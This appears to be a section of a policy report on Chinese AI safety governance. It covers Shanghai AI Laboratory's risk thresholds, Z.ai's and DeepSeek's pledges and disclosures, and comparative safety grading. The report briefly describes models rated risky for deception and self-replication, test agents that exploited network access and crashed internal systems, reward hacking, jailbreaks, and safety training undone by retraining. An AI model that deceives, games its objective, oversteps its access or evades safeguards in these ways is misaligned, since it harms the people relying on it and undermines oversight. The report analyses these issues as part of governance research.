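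Newer reasoning models were significantly better at persuasion than earlier ones. The team's defence against persuasion reduced shifts of opinion by up to 62.36% without harming general ability. However, the new tests measured how well models persuade other models, so the figure does not directly measure how well people would resist.

The laboratory calls its boundaries preliminary. It assigned no zone for collusion because that risk cannot be judged from a model's capability alone. Tse and colleagues point out that testing a model only by feeding it questions and examining its answers gives a lower bound on the worst it could do, because someone with the weights can retrain it. A green rating based on such tests may therefore not hold for modified copies of an open-weight model.

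### Concordia AI's monitoring of company models

Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, whose first report covered the third quarter of 2025. The platform tracks models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, it is the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risk. Concordia AI built it because developers assess their own models without a common standard or independent verification, and one-off tests by outsiders do not track changes over time.

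In its report on the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that companies' safeguards against misuse, the main concern of the London statement, were improving. It also found that safety against loss of control, the risk Yao talks about most, had stagnated.

In August Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform on 19 July, so part of the increase could come from a change in measurement. Such indices are most useful if the method stays the same long enough to distinguish a change in risk from a change in measurement.

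Concordia AI's monitoring lets outsiders compare companies that publish little themselves, but it cannot delay a release. Concordia AI also works with Z.ai. If it rates Z.ai's models while writing guidance with the company's staff, readers will want to know how it keeps the two roles separate.

### Z.ai and the version for open weights

The yellow zone in the original framework assumes that a developer still controls its model, which is often not true in China. In 2025 the laboratory put most of the tested models in the yellow zone for persuasion, where the framework calls for controlled deployment. Controlled deployment was no longer possible for the 13 of the 18 models that had open weights.

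To address this problem, Tse and colleagues keep the red and yellow lines of version 2.0 but want developers to apply them at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for models behind a monitored service. They do not specify how much lower. They also add a fourth consideration, societal resilience, which is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. Open weights can improve it by letting defenders run and adapt strong models on their own computers.

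Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups who might use the weights, from ordinary users to well-resourced actors who can match the developer's staff and computing power. A more capable group can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model, which ordinary users can then download and run. The team therefore considers it necessary to test a retrained version before release, to see how dangerous experts could make the model.

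The consequences of each zone also change. A developer can publish a green model's weights if the risk remains acceptable even for maliciously modified copies. It can release a yellow model in stages, give access only to vetted researchers, or offer the model through its own service while it decides whether to publish the weights. It must suspend or postpone the release of a red model. If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, only measures across the wider ecosystem remain.

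The authors' position on safeguards is close to what the IDAIS group asked of open-weight developers in London. They rate filtering hazardous material out of the training data as one of the most durable defences. Models that never learned the material resist later retraining far better than models patched after training. Researchers have defeated leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, using as few as ten unrelated examples to retrain it. However, filtering does not stop a user from supplying the missing information while the model is running.

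In the adaptation, the team leaves loss of control off its list of risks because it sees no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes that risk worse. The team still keeps version 2.0's red lines on loss of control and promises to add the risk to the list if such evidence appears.

Three of the eight contributors work at Z.ai, which makes the document the clearest sign that a commercial developer has taken up the laboratory's approach. But it contains no pledge by Z.ai to apply the procedure to its own models. The document cites the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, wider access followed, and Z.ai published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This resembles what the document recommends for the yellow zone. However, the account relies on Z.ai's own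 statement and doesn't establish that the company used the framework to decide how to release the model.

There is less evidence of wider adoption. Zhou's page at Tsinghua lists the 2025 test report under Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) and describes it as adopted by "international AI safety institutions", but names no institution or company. The laboratory selected models that were already available, so the inclusion of a company's models in the results does not show that the company cooperated. Companies may use the framework internally without announcing it.

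DeepSeek's policy, like the November document, varies its requirements according to how a model compares with others. Tse and colleagues recommend the heaviest checks for models that exceed the closed frontier, standard checks for models that match it, and light checks for models well below it. The resemblance alone does not show that DeepSeek borrowed the idea, since a company that publishes weights has an obvious reason to consider what its release adds to the models people can already download.

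### What the framework cost, and what companies can take from it

The laboratory arguably gave up very little by writing the framework and the report. It is not a frontier commercial developer, so if one of its own models landed in the red zone, it would lose a research release, whereas Alibaba or Moonshot could lose customers to a competitor. The strictest rule, suspension, did not apply to any of the models in the 2025 report, and the laboratory had no power to stop their release because they belonged to other developers. The framework is therefore good evidence that the laboratory takes catastrophic risk seriously, but weak evidence of what it would do if safety required it to give up more.

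The case for the framework is that it saves others work and supplies some of the test methods that the Beijing signatories had found missing. A company that starts today can adopt the laboratory's risk areas and thresholds and use DeepSafe, a testing toolkit the laboratory has published with more than 25 datasets. It can also hire people who know how to run the tests; the February 2026 report alone has 21 authors, all from the laboratory.

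Z.ai's staff have already worked with the framework's thresholds, so at least some of the laboratory's methods have reached a company. The argument that its researchers will also move to companies is weaker. It is still a guess, and checking it would require hiring records.

The laboratory tests models that are already available, when a bad result can only serve as a warning. A company would also have to run the same tests before release, early enough to hold the model back.

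## Z.ai and the company safety pledges of 2024 and 2025

Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, was the only Chinese company among the first signatories of an international safety pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It promised to publish a frontier safety framework by February 2025, but in 2026 it told the Future of Life Institute that it had not yet published one. By then it had also signed a second, Chinese pledge with 16 other companies. Z.ai was the only Chinese developer to answer the Institute's 2026 survey, so there is more information to compare with its promises than with those of its competitors.

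### What companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, with 16 signatories. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy held in a database of AI policy documents, contains the full text. Signatories had to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework was meant to demonstrate how they were meeting eight commitments:

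1. Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how the company chose them.
3. Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds.
4. Set out what happens if a model reaches a threshold. If safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough, do not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Keep investing in the ability to do all this.
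6. Assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources.
7. Tell the public how the company is carrying out its promises.
8. Explain how outsiders, such as governments and academics, take part in assessing the risks.

The second and fourth commitments come closest to what the IDAIS scientists wanted. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed their red lines in Beijing two months before his company promised in Seoul to define its own limits. The UK government highlighted the promise not to deploy dangerous models and noted that it covered a Chinese company.

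The pledge is voluntary and covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company slightly behind the leaders could argue that its models are exempt. Signatories may also withhold information that is commercially sensitive or would increase risk, although they should still share it with trusted parties such as their home government.

MiniMax and Lee Kai-Fu's start-up 01.AI joined later, bringing the Chinese total to three. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the pledge, records that organisations were added on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris deadline. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported the Chinese additions that day. Alibaba and DeepSeek had still not signed by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

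None of the three is among the twelve developers with published policies listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which is undated but predates Anthropic's 2026 revision. The list includes ten of the 16 original signatories. IBM, Samsung and the French company Mistral are among the others missing along with Z.ai, so companies outside China also missed the deadline.

### The Chinese pledge and its second round

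On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance. The alliance has close ties to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank of the industry ministry. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists the signatories by their legal names. The 17 include Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and 01.AI, but not Moonshot.

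| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | AI Industry Alliance, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats | Red-teaming before a release or update, with priority for general abilities and for fields such as education, health care and finance |
| Staffing | Roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | A designated leader and specialised safety teams |
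| Limits | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines" |
| A model that is too dangerous | Do not develop or deploy it | No equivalent |
| Frontier risk | The subject of the whole pledge | Research on risks such as bias and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots |
| Open-source releases | No separate clause | Appropriate safety measures |
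| Publication | A safety framework by a fixed date | Disclosure of safety measures and risks, with no date |

The Chinese pledge is more specific about staffing and addresses open-source releases, which matter greatly for these companies, but it is much weaker on limits. A company could meet the testing clause by checking whether its model gives sound medical advice, without checking whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

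According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), CAICT followed up by asking signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on their safety teams and evaluation datasets so that it could compile best practices. It also encouraged them to share their risk evaluation methods, and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as references. Concordia AI called the pledge the strongest collective position yet from Chinese industry on AI safety, though without binding enforcement.

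The second round came on 26 July 2025 at a meeting in Shanghai that CnAISDA hosted and Andrew Yao attended. CAICT presented a revised text there with Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and another institute. CAICT's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation. It also extends the sixth to the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios", which brings the text somewhat closer to the scientists' concern about misuse. But it removes the earlier mention of uncontrollable elements in AI agents, and so moves further from their concern about loss of control.

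AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this round. That absence is hard to interpret because CAICT's announcement names no company signatories. An anonymous commenter on the AI Frontiers article disputes that there was anything to sign, writing that the second round was only a plan for future work and that DeepSeek and other large companies had disclosed that same month how they had carried out the first pledge. Those disclosures could be the best evidence of whether the December pledge changed anything, but the commenter does not describe their contents.

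### Whether the promises converge

A month after the December pledge, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who also co-wrote the study of CnAISDA, published *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer 2025). He points to similar and sometimes identical wording in the pledge and the Seoul commitments, and concludes that the Chinese drafters probably drew directly on the Seoul text. He adds that China often launches a domestic version of an idea before joining the international one, as when it announced its own global governance initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's 2023 summit.

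Singer thinks the domestic pledge may carry more weight than a voluntary text usually does. Recommendations from the same alliance in 2019 and 2020 became a basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. He concedes that the Chinese text has no counterpart to Seoul's red lines, and suggests that the government did not want to appear to be overregulating AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

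The Seoul signatories promised to use red-teaming to identify severe threats, but the testing clause in the Chinese pledge doesn't mention such threats. He therefore overstates the similarity when he writes that companies promised this in both pledges.

China Media Project thinks the resemblance is misleading because Chinese regulators have given the shared words a different meaning. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to the CAC's standards, under which red-teaming means working through the question bank, with political security first. The standards had been in preparation since February 2024, so the companies knew about them when they signed.

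The group also asked the companies' models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, a subject that the sample test questions treat as a threat to national unity. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and a DeepSeek model recommended none and replied with stock statements about the government's protection of ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model suggested some.

These answers are good evidence that the companies enforce content-safety rules, but the law requires this. A company's models would give the same answers about Uyghur culture even if the company also tested them for knowledge of weapons. The wording of the December pledge doesn't clearly support either reading, since the fields it singles out for testing suggest more concern with reliable products than with catastrophe or politics.

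The case for convergence among experts has become stronger since then. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in the second version of the government-backed risk framework. In September 2026 Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and prioritise them, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*.

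Singer had hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul pledge before the Paris summit and publish safety frameworks. Two more signed, but AI Frontiers reported that none of the three Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments by October 2025. Up to that point, the companies had converged with Western ones mainly in what they promised.

### Z.ai's ties to the scientists

Researchers from Tsinghua University, where Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan all work, founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019. The company began releasing its GLM models in March 2021, according to CAISI, the American government centre that tests AI models. It listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, valued at $7 billion, and has since announced plans to also list in Shanghai.

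Z.ai's leaders have also supported the scientists in public. Zhang Peng and the company's founder, Tang Jie, signed IDAIS statements. In October 2025, Zhang Peng signed another statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. None of the other eight companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index had a corporate leader who signed. If personal ties and shared concern were enough to turn the scientists' requests into company policy, Z.ai should have been among the first to publish such a policy.

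In July 2026, as Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to China's best open models, Tang argued that AI security comes from openness, not barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). That position also suits Z.ai, which publishes its models' weights. It is hard to reconcile with the London request for strong access controls on the models most capable of cyberattacks, unless those controls are temporary.

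### What Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute

Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in both 2025 and 2026, and some of its answers changed. In July 2025 it said that its safety framework was published and being implemented (Future of Life Institute, 2025). In 2026 it chose the option for companies with no official framework published. The later answer is more credible, since it is less flattering to the company and agrees with what AI Frontiers and METR found. Z.ai may have had another document in mind in 2025, or may have misread the question.

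Z.ai became more open about its safety staffing. In 2025 it declined to describe its safety teams, citing confidentiality. In 2026 it reported a "Safety Center" with at least ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as filtering harmful requests and stopping users from getting around a model's refusals. xAI, Elon Musk's company, had reported four such staff the year before. Companies were asked on the survey form to distinguish product safety from longer-term research, and Z.ai listed no team for longer-term research.

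Z.ai's answers on testing are the hardest to interpret. The Institute asked whether, before release, companies had deliberately trained a model to excel at dangerous tasks to see how harmful it could become. Such tests are especially important for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can train them in the same way. In 2025 Z.ai claimed to have run these tests in five areas: biology, chemistry, cyber offence, persuasion and "political". Z.ai added the last area, which was not on the Institute's list. This fits China Media Project's argument that Chinese companies treat political content as a safety risk alongside weapons.

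In 2026 Z.ai appears to have claimed such tests in only one area, deception and autonomy. It may have cut back on testing, changed its priorities or understood the question differently. It gave no results with either answer. OpenAI did not run these tests on its closed flagship model, but it had run them on an open-weight model and published the findings.

Z.ai also said in 2026 that it had not commissioned independent organisations to test its most capable model for dangerous abilities before release. The other four companies that responded had all done so. The form listed GLM-4.6 as Z.ai's model, but Z.ai may have answered for a newer one, as OpenAI did.

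The survey also covered internal deployment, the use of a model by a company's own staff, often before public release. A model that escapes control could do harm without ever being released. Z.ai appears to have answered that it keeps records of internal use for at least 30 days, searches them for abnormal behaviour by staff or models, and monitors suspicious outputs live. The Institute credited the company with some meaningful measures of this kind. If Z.ai applies them as described, they address loss of control more directly than anything in the Chinese pledge.

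In 2025 Z.ai reported having four of the five emergency preparations on the Institute's list, including a plan with a named commander and the ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. By 2026 it also reported the fifth, a full live drill. However, it cannot withdraw copies of its open weights that others have already downloaded.

Z.ai says it has a written policy to notify regulators if testing shows that a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk. OpenAI told the Institute that it had no such written requirement. Z.ai's policy is hard to assess, however, because the company has not published the threshold.

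Z.ai also says it has an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence, or AGI, under human control. In 2025 it said it had not published the plan because its models had not reached that level. A year later it said this was because the field was developing quickly and the solutions were still uncertain. But that uncertainty is also a reason to publish the plan, since other researchers could help reduce it if they could read the plan.

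### The GLM releases of 2026

The Institute found no detailed specification of how Z.ai intends its early 2026 model, GLM-5, to behave. Google DeepMind, Meta and four other companies in the Institute's index had not published one for their models either.

The staged release of GLM-5.3 in August is better evidence of a change in conduct, though Z.ai's own account is the only source for it. Holding back the weights is a competitive disadvantage for a company that competes on open models. The release also came close to meeting two of the London requests: early access for vetted defenders and delayed release of models with dangerous cyber capabilities.

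The delay did not settle whether the model was safe to publish. According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 performed about as well as one of Anthropic's own models on some hacking tests and had weak safeguards. Anthropic is a competitor with a commercial interest in doubts about open-weight models, but the finding is specific enough for others to check.

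In September Z.ai announced that business customers would be able to use its models without the company keeping their data. China Daily's *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (2026) called it one of the strictest privacy arrangements from a major Chinese provider. This arrangement helps Z.ai meet the data clause of the December 2024 pledge, but it could also make misuse harder to investigate unless the company keeps separate safety records.

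Z.ai does not seem to have issued a safety framework since July 2026, although the press could have missed one on its website. The closest document is the November framework for open-weight models that its staff wrote with Concordia AI, but it does not commit Z.ai to anything.

### The promises one by one

Z.ai's record on the Seoul pledge is as follows. The numbers are those of the eight commitments above.

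| Commitment | What is known | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Framework by February 2025 | None by summer 2026, apparently none since | Not kept |
| 1. Assess risks | Z.ai says it released the same version it had evaluated, but gave no results in the survey | Cannot be known |
| 2. Set thresholds and explain them | No published thresholds, though internal ones may exist | Not kept in public |
| 3. Link safeguards to thresholds | Some safeguards described, but no thresholds to compare them with | Not kept in public |
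| 4. Set out when to stop | GLM-5.3 delayed, but no published rule | Not kept in public; whether Z.ai would stop is unknown |
| 5. Keep investing | At least ten safety staff in 2026, no earlier figure | Cannot be known |
| 6. Assign roles and resources | A safety team and an incident commander, but no clear governance structure, according to the Institute | Partly kept |
| 7. Inform the public | Two surveys and a statement on GLM-5.3 | Partly kept |
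| 8. Explain the role of outsiders | Security partners for GLM-5.3, but no general account | Mostly not kept |

Z.ai has done better on the six Chinese commitments, partly because they require less. It has the safety team required by the first, but it did not name the person in charge in its survey answers and has not published its risk baselines. It reports doing the pre-release testing required by the second. Its privacy option covers part of the third, but outsiders cannot tell how well it protects its training data, or its infrastructure, which the fourth covers. The fifth concerns transparency, and Z.ai has disclosed more than DeepSeek and Alibaba had by mid-2026, according to the Institute. Its work with Concordia AI contributes to the frontier research called for in the sixth.

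It is much harder to show that signing caused any of this. Nobody outside the company knows how many safety staff Z.ai had before May 2024 or how it tested its models then. The Institute attributes the company's overall rating, a D-, largely to Chinese regulation, which applies whether or not a company has signed a pledge. Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 more than two years after the Seoul summit and gave the danger of misuse as its reason.

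As far as is known, DeepSeek never joined the Seoul pledge, yet it published a risk policy in December 2026, when Z.ai, which had signed, apparently still had none. Moonshot signed neither pledge but announced safety measures in October 2026. Signing was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a Chinese company to publish its safety policy. The pledges' clearest effect so far has been to give outsiders a dated promise to hold Z.ai to.

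## What nine companies have disclosed about safety testing

Two reviews from 2026 compare Z.ai's record with those of its competitors. In October, SemiAnalysis reported how often nine Chinese developers had published safety results for the models they released. In July, the Future of Life Institute published the summer edition of its AI Safety Index, in which experts grade nine companies, three of them Chinese, on a wider range of practices. Both cover the period before Moonshot announced its safety measures and DeepSeek published its risk policy.

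### How SemiAnalysis made its count

The nine developers are Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai. SemiAnalysis collected 857 models they released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to Arab 48, 741 of these were meant for products and 116 for research. SemiAnalysis recorded each model's release date, its licence and whether its weights were available. It then searched launch notes, technical reports and model cards (the short descriptions that developers publish with a model) for safety results.

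SemiAnalysis counted a release if one of these documents gave a figure or a substantive finding about harmful answers, ways around the model's safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. It did not count general claims of testing or apply a flagship model's result to its smaller versions.

The following breakdown takes its main totals from The Indian Express and the number of results published after launch from a Russian news report, SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026).

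| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Specific result after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| Specific result, timing not reported | 6 | 0.7% |
| Neither a specific result nor in the "no disclosure" group | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The first three rows add up to the 31 releases (3.6%) with a published result. The figures of six and 13 come from subtraction, and neither news report explains them. The 13 may be releases with a safety statement too vague to count as a result. Including them would raise the share to only 5.1%.

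Among the 16 models whose results appeared after launch, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. Six weeks may be tolerable for a model that runs only on the company's own service, because the company can still add safeguards. If the company has released the model's weights, it can no longer withhold the model when a bad result appears six weeks later.

SecurityLab treats reasoning models as the most noticeable gap, since 93% of them had no published results. That share is slightly lower than the share for all releases, so companies seem to have been a little more open about reasoning models than about the rest. The missing results still matter more for reasoning models, because they were the ones Shanghai AI Laboratory had placed in its yellow zone for deception and self-replication.

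The nine results available at launch were also narrow. Only four described how safely the model behaves, and only three documents covered its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological harm. Those three are about 0.4% of the 857, a more useful figure for catastrophic risk than 3.6%, in which a toxicity score counts as much as a test of weapons knowledge.

### How much the percentage depends on what is counted

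The 857 releases include many that nobody would expect to be dangerous. Even if all 31 results were for product models, leaving out the research models would raise the share with results only from 3.6% to 4.2%. Leaving out minor product releases could matter much more. If only one release in ten (86) was a major model, and all 31 results were for those, the share would be 36%, and the share with results at launch would be about 10%. This example is invented, but it shows that the 3.6% alone is weak evidence of how companies treat their most capable models.

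The figure is also lower because the count begins in 2021, about three years before the Seoul pledge. Few developers anywhere were testing for dangerous capabilities in 2021. A company that began publishing results in 2025 would still have four years of earlier releases counted against it.

SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their individual percentages, because the companies name versions and sizes differently. For example, a company that releases a model in six sizes and publishes results only for the largest would score one in six, while a competitor that releases only the largest size and publishes the same results would score 100%. The smaller models are usually less capable, so the first company has not necessarily been less careful. News reports on the count give only combined totals for the nine companies.

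There is no American figure to compare with the 3.6%. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or similar documents for some major launches. If SemiAnalysis applied its method to these companies, their smaller and experimental models would lower their percentages too. They would probably still do better than the Chinese companies, but the count doesn't show by how much.

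### No frontier model with all three kinds of test

SemiAnalysis also reported that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. This narrower finding avoids most of the problems above because minor releases and differences in how companies name their models do not affect it.

The standard is fairly demanding because a company must cover all three areas, so publishing thorough cyber tests but nothing on biology would not meet it. SecurityLab reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to meeting it, which fits with Z.ai's decision to delay publishing that model's weights.

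The companies could have run existing tests on their own models before release. Shanghai AI Laboratory had published tests in all three areas in July 2025 and had run them on models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. This finding is the most relevant in the SemiAnalysis report to what Yao, Zhang and Xue wanted, since all five IDAIS statements included a call for developers to test their models against limits on dangerous capabilities.

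### How the AI Safety Index makes its grades

Unlike SemiAnalysis, the Future of Life Institute compares Chinese and foreign companies directly. The summer 2026 edition of its comparison covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, and the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains up to 3 June 2026, using public documents, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey.

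Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade only in the domains that matched his or her expertise, using an absolute standard and deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute converted the letters into numbers on the American scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score.

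Every domain therefore counts equally, although Information Sharing has ten indicators and Existential Safety has four. Small differences can also change a company's letter grade. OpenAI received a C because its overall score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

The panel includes Zeng Yi and Stuart Russell, a co-founder of IDAIS. Both have publicly supported stronger safety measures, so they are unlikely to be neutral about the practices they grade. Zeng's presence makes it harder to argue that the panel knows nothing about China. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see whether he judged the Chinese companies differently from the other panelists.

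### Grades for Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ | C+ | F | F | F | D- | F |
| Current Harms | B- | C | C- | C- | D- | F | F |
| Safety Frameworks | B- | C+ | D- | D- | F | D | F |
| Existential Safety | D+ | D+ | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and Accountability | B | C | F | D- | F | F | F |
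| Information Sharing | B+ | B- | D | D | D- | D | D- |
| **Overall, summer 2026** | C+ | C | D- | D- | F | F | F |
| **Overall, winter 2025** | C+ | C+ | D | D- | D | D | Not graded |

Risk Assessment is the domain closest to SemiAnalysis's narrower finding. It covers tests for dangerous capabilities, trials of how much a model helps people cause harm, and access for outside testers before release. All three Chinese companies failed it, as did Mistral, and xAI only just passed.

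The Existential Safety domain addresses the risk that Yao talks about most. It covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. All three Chinese companies also failed this domain, as did Meta, xAI and Mistral, and the highest grade was a D+.

The Future of Life Institute's winter edition used evidence up to 8 November 2025. Over the following seven months, Z.ai's grade fell from a D to a D- and DeepSeek's from a D to an F, while Alibaba's stayed at D-. OpenAI's and xAI's grades also fell, and only Meta's improved. Because four of the eight companies' grades fell, part of the decline may come from stricter grading rather than worse conduct.

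The two editions are similar enough for a rough comparison. The Institute kept 35 indicators, added two and brought in one new reviewer. Both new indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, are in the Current Harms domain, which is therefore the least comparable over time.

### The objection about Western habits

Critics often object that such indexes reward the Western habit of publishing internal rules and test results. Chinese companies might do similar work under government supervision and tell the public less about it. The Institute also raised this problem in 2025. It now gives reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese laws, standards and draft rules for each domain, so they don't judge Chinese companies by American and European assumptions.

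The simplest way to test the objection is to leave out Information Sharing, the domain that most directly rewards openness. Across the other five domains, Z.ai and Alibaba each average roughly 0.8, DeepSeek about 0.4 and Anthropic about 2.5. All four would keep the same overall letter grade.

But this isn't conclusive, because publication affects the other domains too. The Safety Frameworks domain assesses published frameworks, and in Risk Assessment, reviewers can give credit only for tests they know about. If Alibaba ran excellent biological tests but didn't disclose them, it would fail in the same way as a company that ran none.

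Current Harms depends least on what companies choose to publish. Four of its nine indicators are safety benchmarks run by outside organisations, which can test a model without the developer's help. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C- in Current Harms, one step below OpenAI and ahead of Meta, xAI and Mistral. They were five steps below OpenAI in Information Sharing and six steps below it in Risk Assessment. The objection therefore has some force, because two of the three Chinese companies look much closer to their American competitors when the evidence comes from outsiders.

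DeepSeek's D- in Current Harms is better than its overall F but still well below the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba. The domain also covers work for armed forces and legal claims over harm to users, so lawsuits against OpenAI may have narrowed its gap with Alibaba as much as Alibaba's benchmark results did.

The domain also mostly measures everyday safety, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests or protects private data, so a good grade is weak evidence about catastrophic risk.

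xAI and Mistral both failed. xAI scored below Z.ai and Alibaba, and Mistral scored below DeepSeek, so the Index does not simply favour Western companies either. Z.ai answered the survey and Alibaba did not, yet their overall scores differ by only 0.01, so answering does not seem to have raised Z.ai's score much.

The Institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely to Chinese regulation. The reviewers seem to have given the companies some credit for it, which would explain why Z.ai and Alibaba got a D- for safety frameworks they had not published. But the reviewers described leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

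Chinese regulation does not appear to make that judgement unfair. SemiAnalysis reads the binding rules as not requiring checks for catastrophic risks, so the companies had little regulation to rely on in place of their own tests.

### Tests that the public never sees

Some testing happens outside the documents that SemiAnalysis searched. In July 2025 CAICT, the state think tank involved in the Chinese safety pledge, tested 15 models from developers including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. It did not name the models behind most of the results it reported, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Readers can't match an anonymous result to a release, so such tests could not raise the 3.6% even if the models did well. In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of tests.

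A company's silence may also reflect pressure from the state. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, describes how Z.ai kept a public list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found. Z.ai said the list included only vulnerabilities that were already public. It later removed the list from its website and announced that future findings would go through state databases. Colville takes this as a sign that companies can disclose only what the government lets them.

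Foreign readers would probably also learn less about an accident at a Chinese company than about a similar one at OpenAI or Anthropic, whether or not the Chinese company handled it well. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American federal law does not guarantee public disclosure either, but OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents involving their AI agents in 2026.

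Chinese developers do publish some relevant information in technical papers. Colville found descriptions of agents that exploited network access their test environments already allowed, and in some cases crashed internal systems. None of the papers described an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or causing an incident in someone else's systems. In June, Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper on reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task. The team concluded that training a model for long enough on an imperfect goal inevitably leads to reward hacking. Such a paper helps other researchers, but a general finding about training would not count as a safety result for a particular release.

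Publication can also make a company look more careful than it is. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally as they approached their red lines. All four had published frameworks and received the four highest grades.

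Disclosure is therefore an imperfect measure of how carefully a company works. Both reviews could have missed good private testing, especially at companies as large as Alibaba and Tencent. It seems less likely that all nine companies had thorough and reassuring results for their best models and none published the full set, since good results would help them win cautious customers abroad. But this is a guess about their incentives. Publication is also part of making the kind of safety case that the Venice signatories wanted.

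## DeepSeek from undisclosed testing to a published risk policy

DeepSeek became famous abroad in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. Afterwards, it published some ordinary safety tests, reportedly ran others that it kept private, and released the weights of at least one major model without documenting any safety tests. On 3 December 2026, it published a summary of how it decides whether a model is too dangerous to offer for download. The policy takes its red lines from Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and gives an internal committee power over the riskiest releases. DeepSeek had removed the document from its website by 4 December.

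### The tests published with R1

DeepSeek's models had attracted safety complaints before R1. Singer mentions an earlier, weaker model that users could easily jailbreak, or trick into answering requests it would normally refuse. It reportedly gave one user a recipe for methamphetamine.

DeepSeek published its first safety evaluation in *Nature* in September 2025, about eight months after releasing R1. According to *Chapter 10 of DeepSeek-R1*, an online summary of the safety material, the company used six standard benchmarks and its own tests, which covered 28 kinds of harm in four domains. The company found R1 about as safe as other frontier models on the general benchmarks but weaker on intellectual property. Longterm Wiki's *DeepSeek Warns of Jailbreak Risks in Open-Source AI Models* says DeepSeek also found open models, including R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, particularly vulnerable to jailbreaks.

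Such tests mainly show how often a model gives a harmful answer, so they are not dangerous-capability tests.

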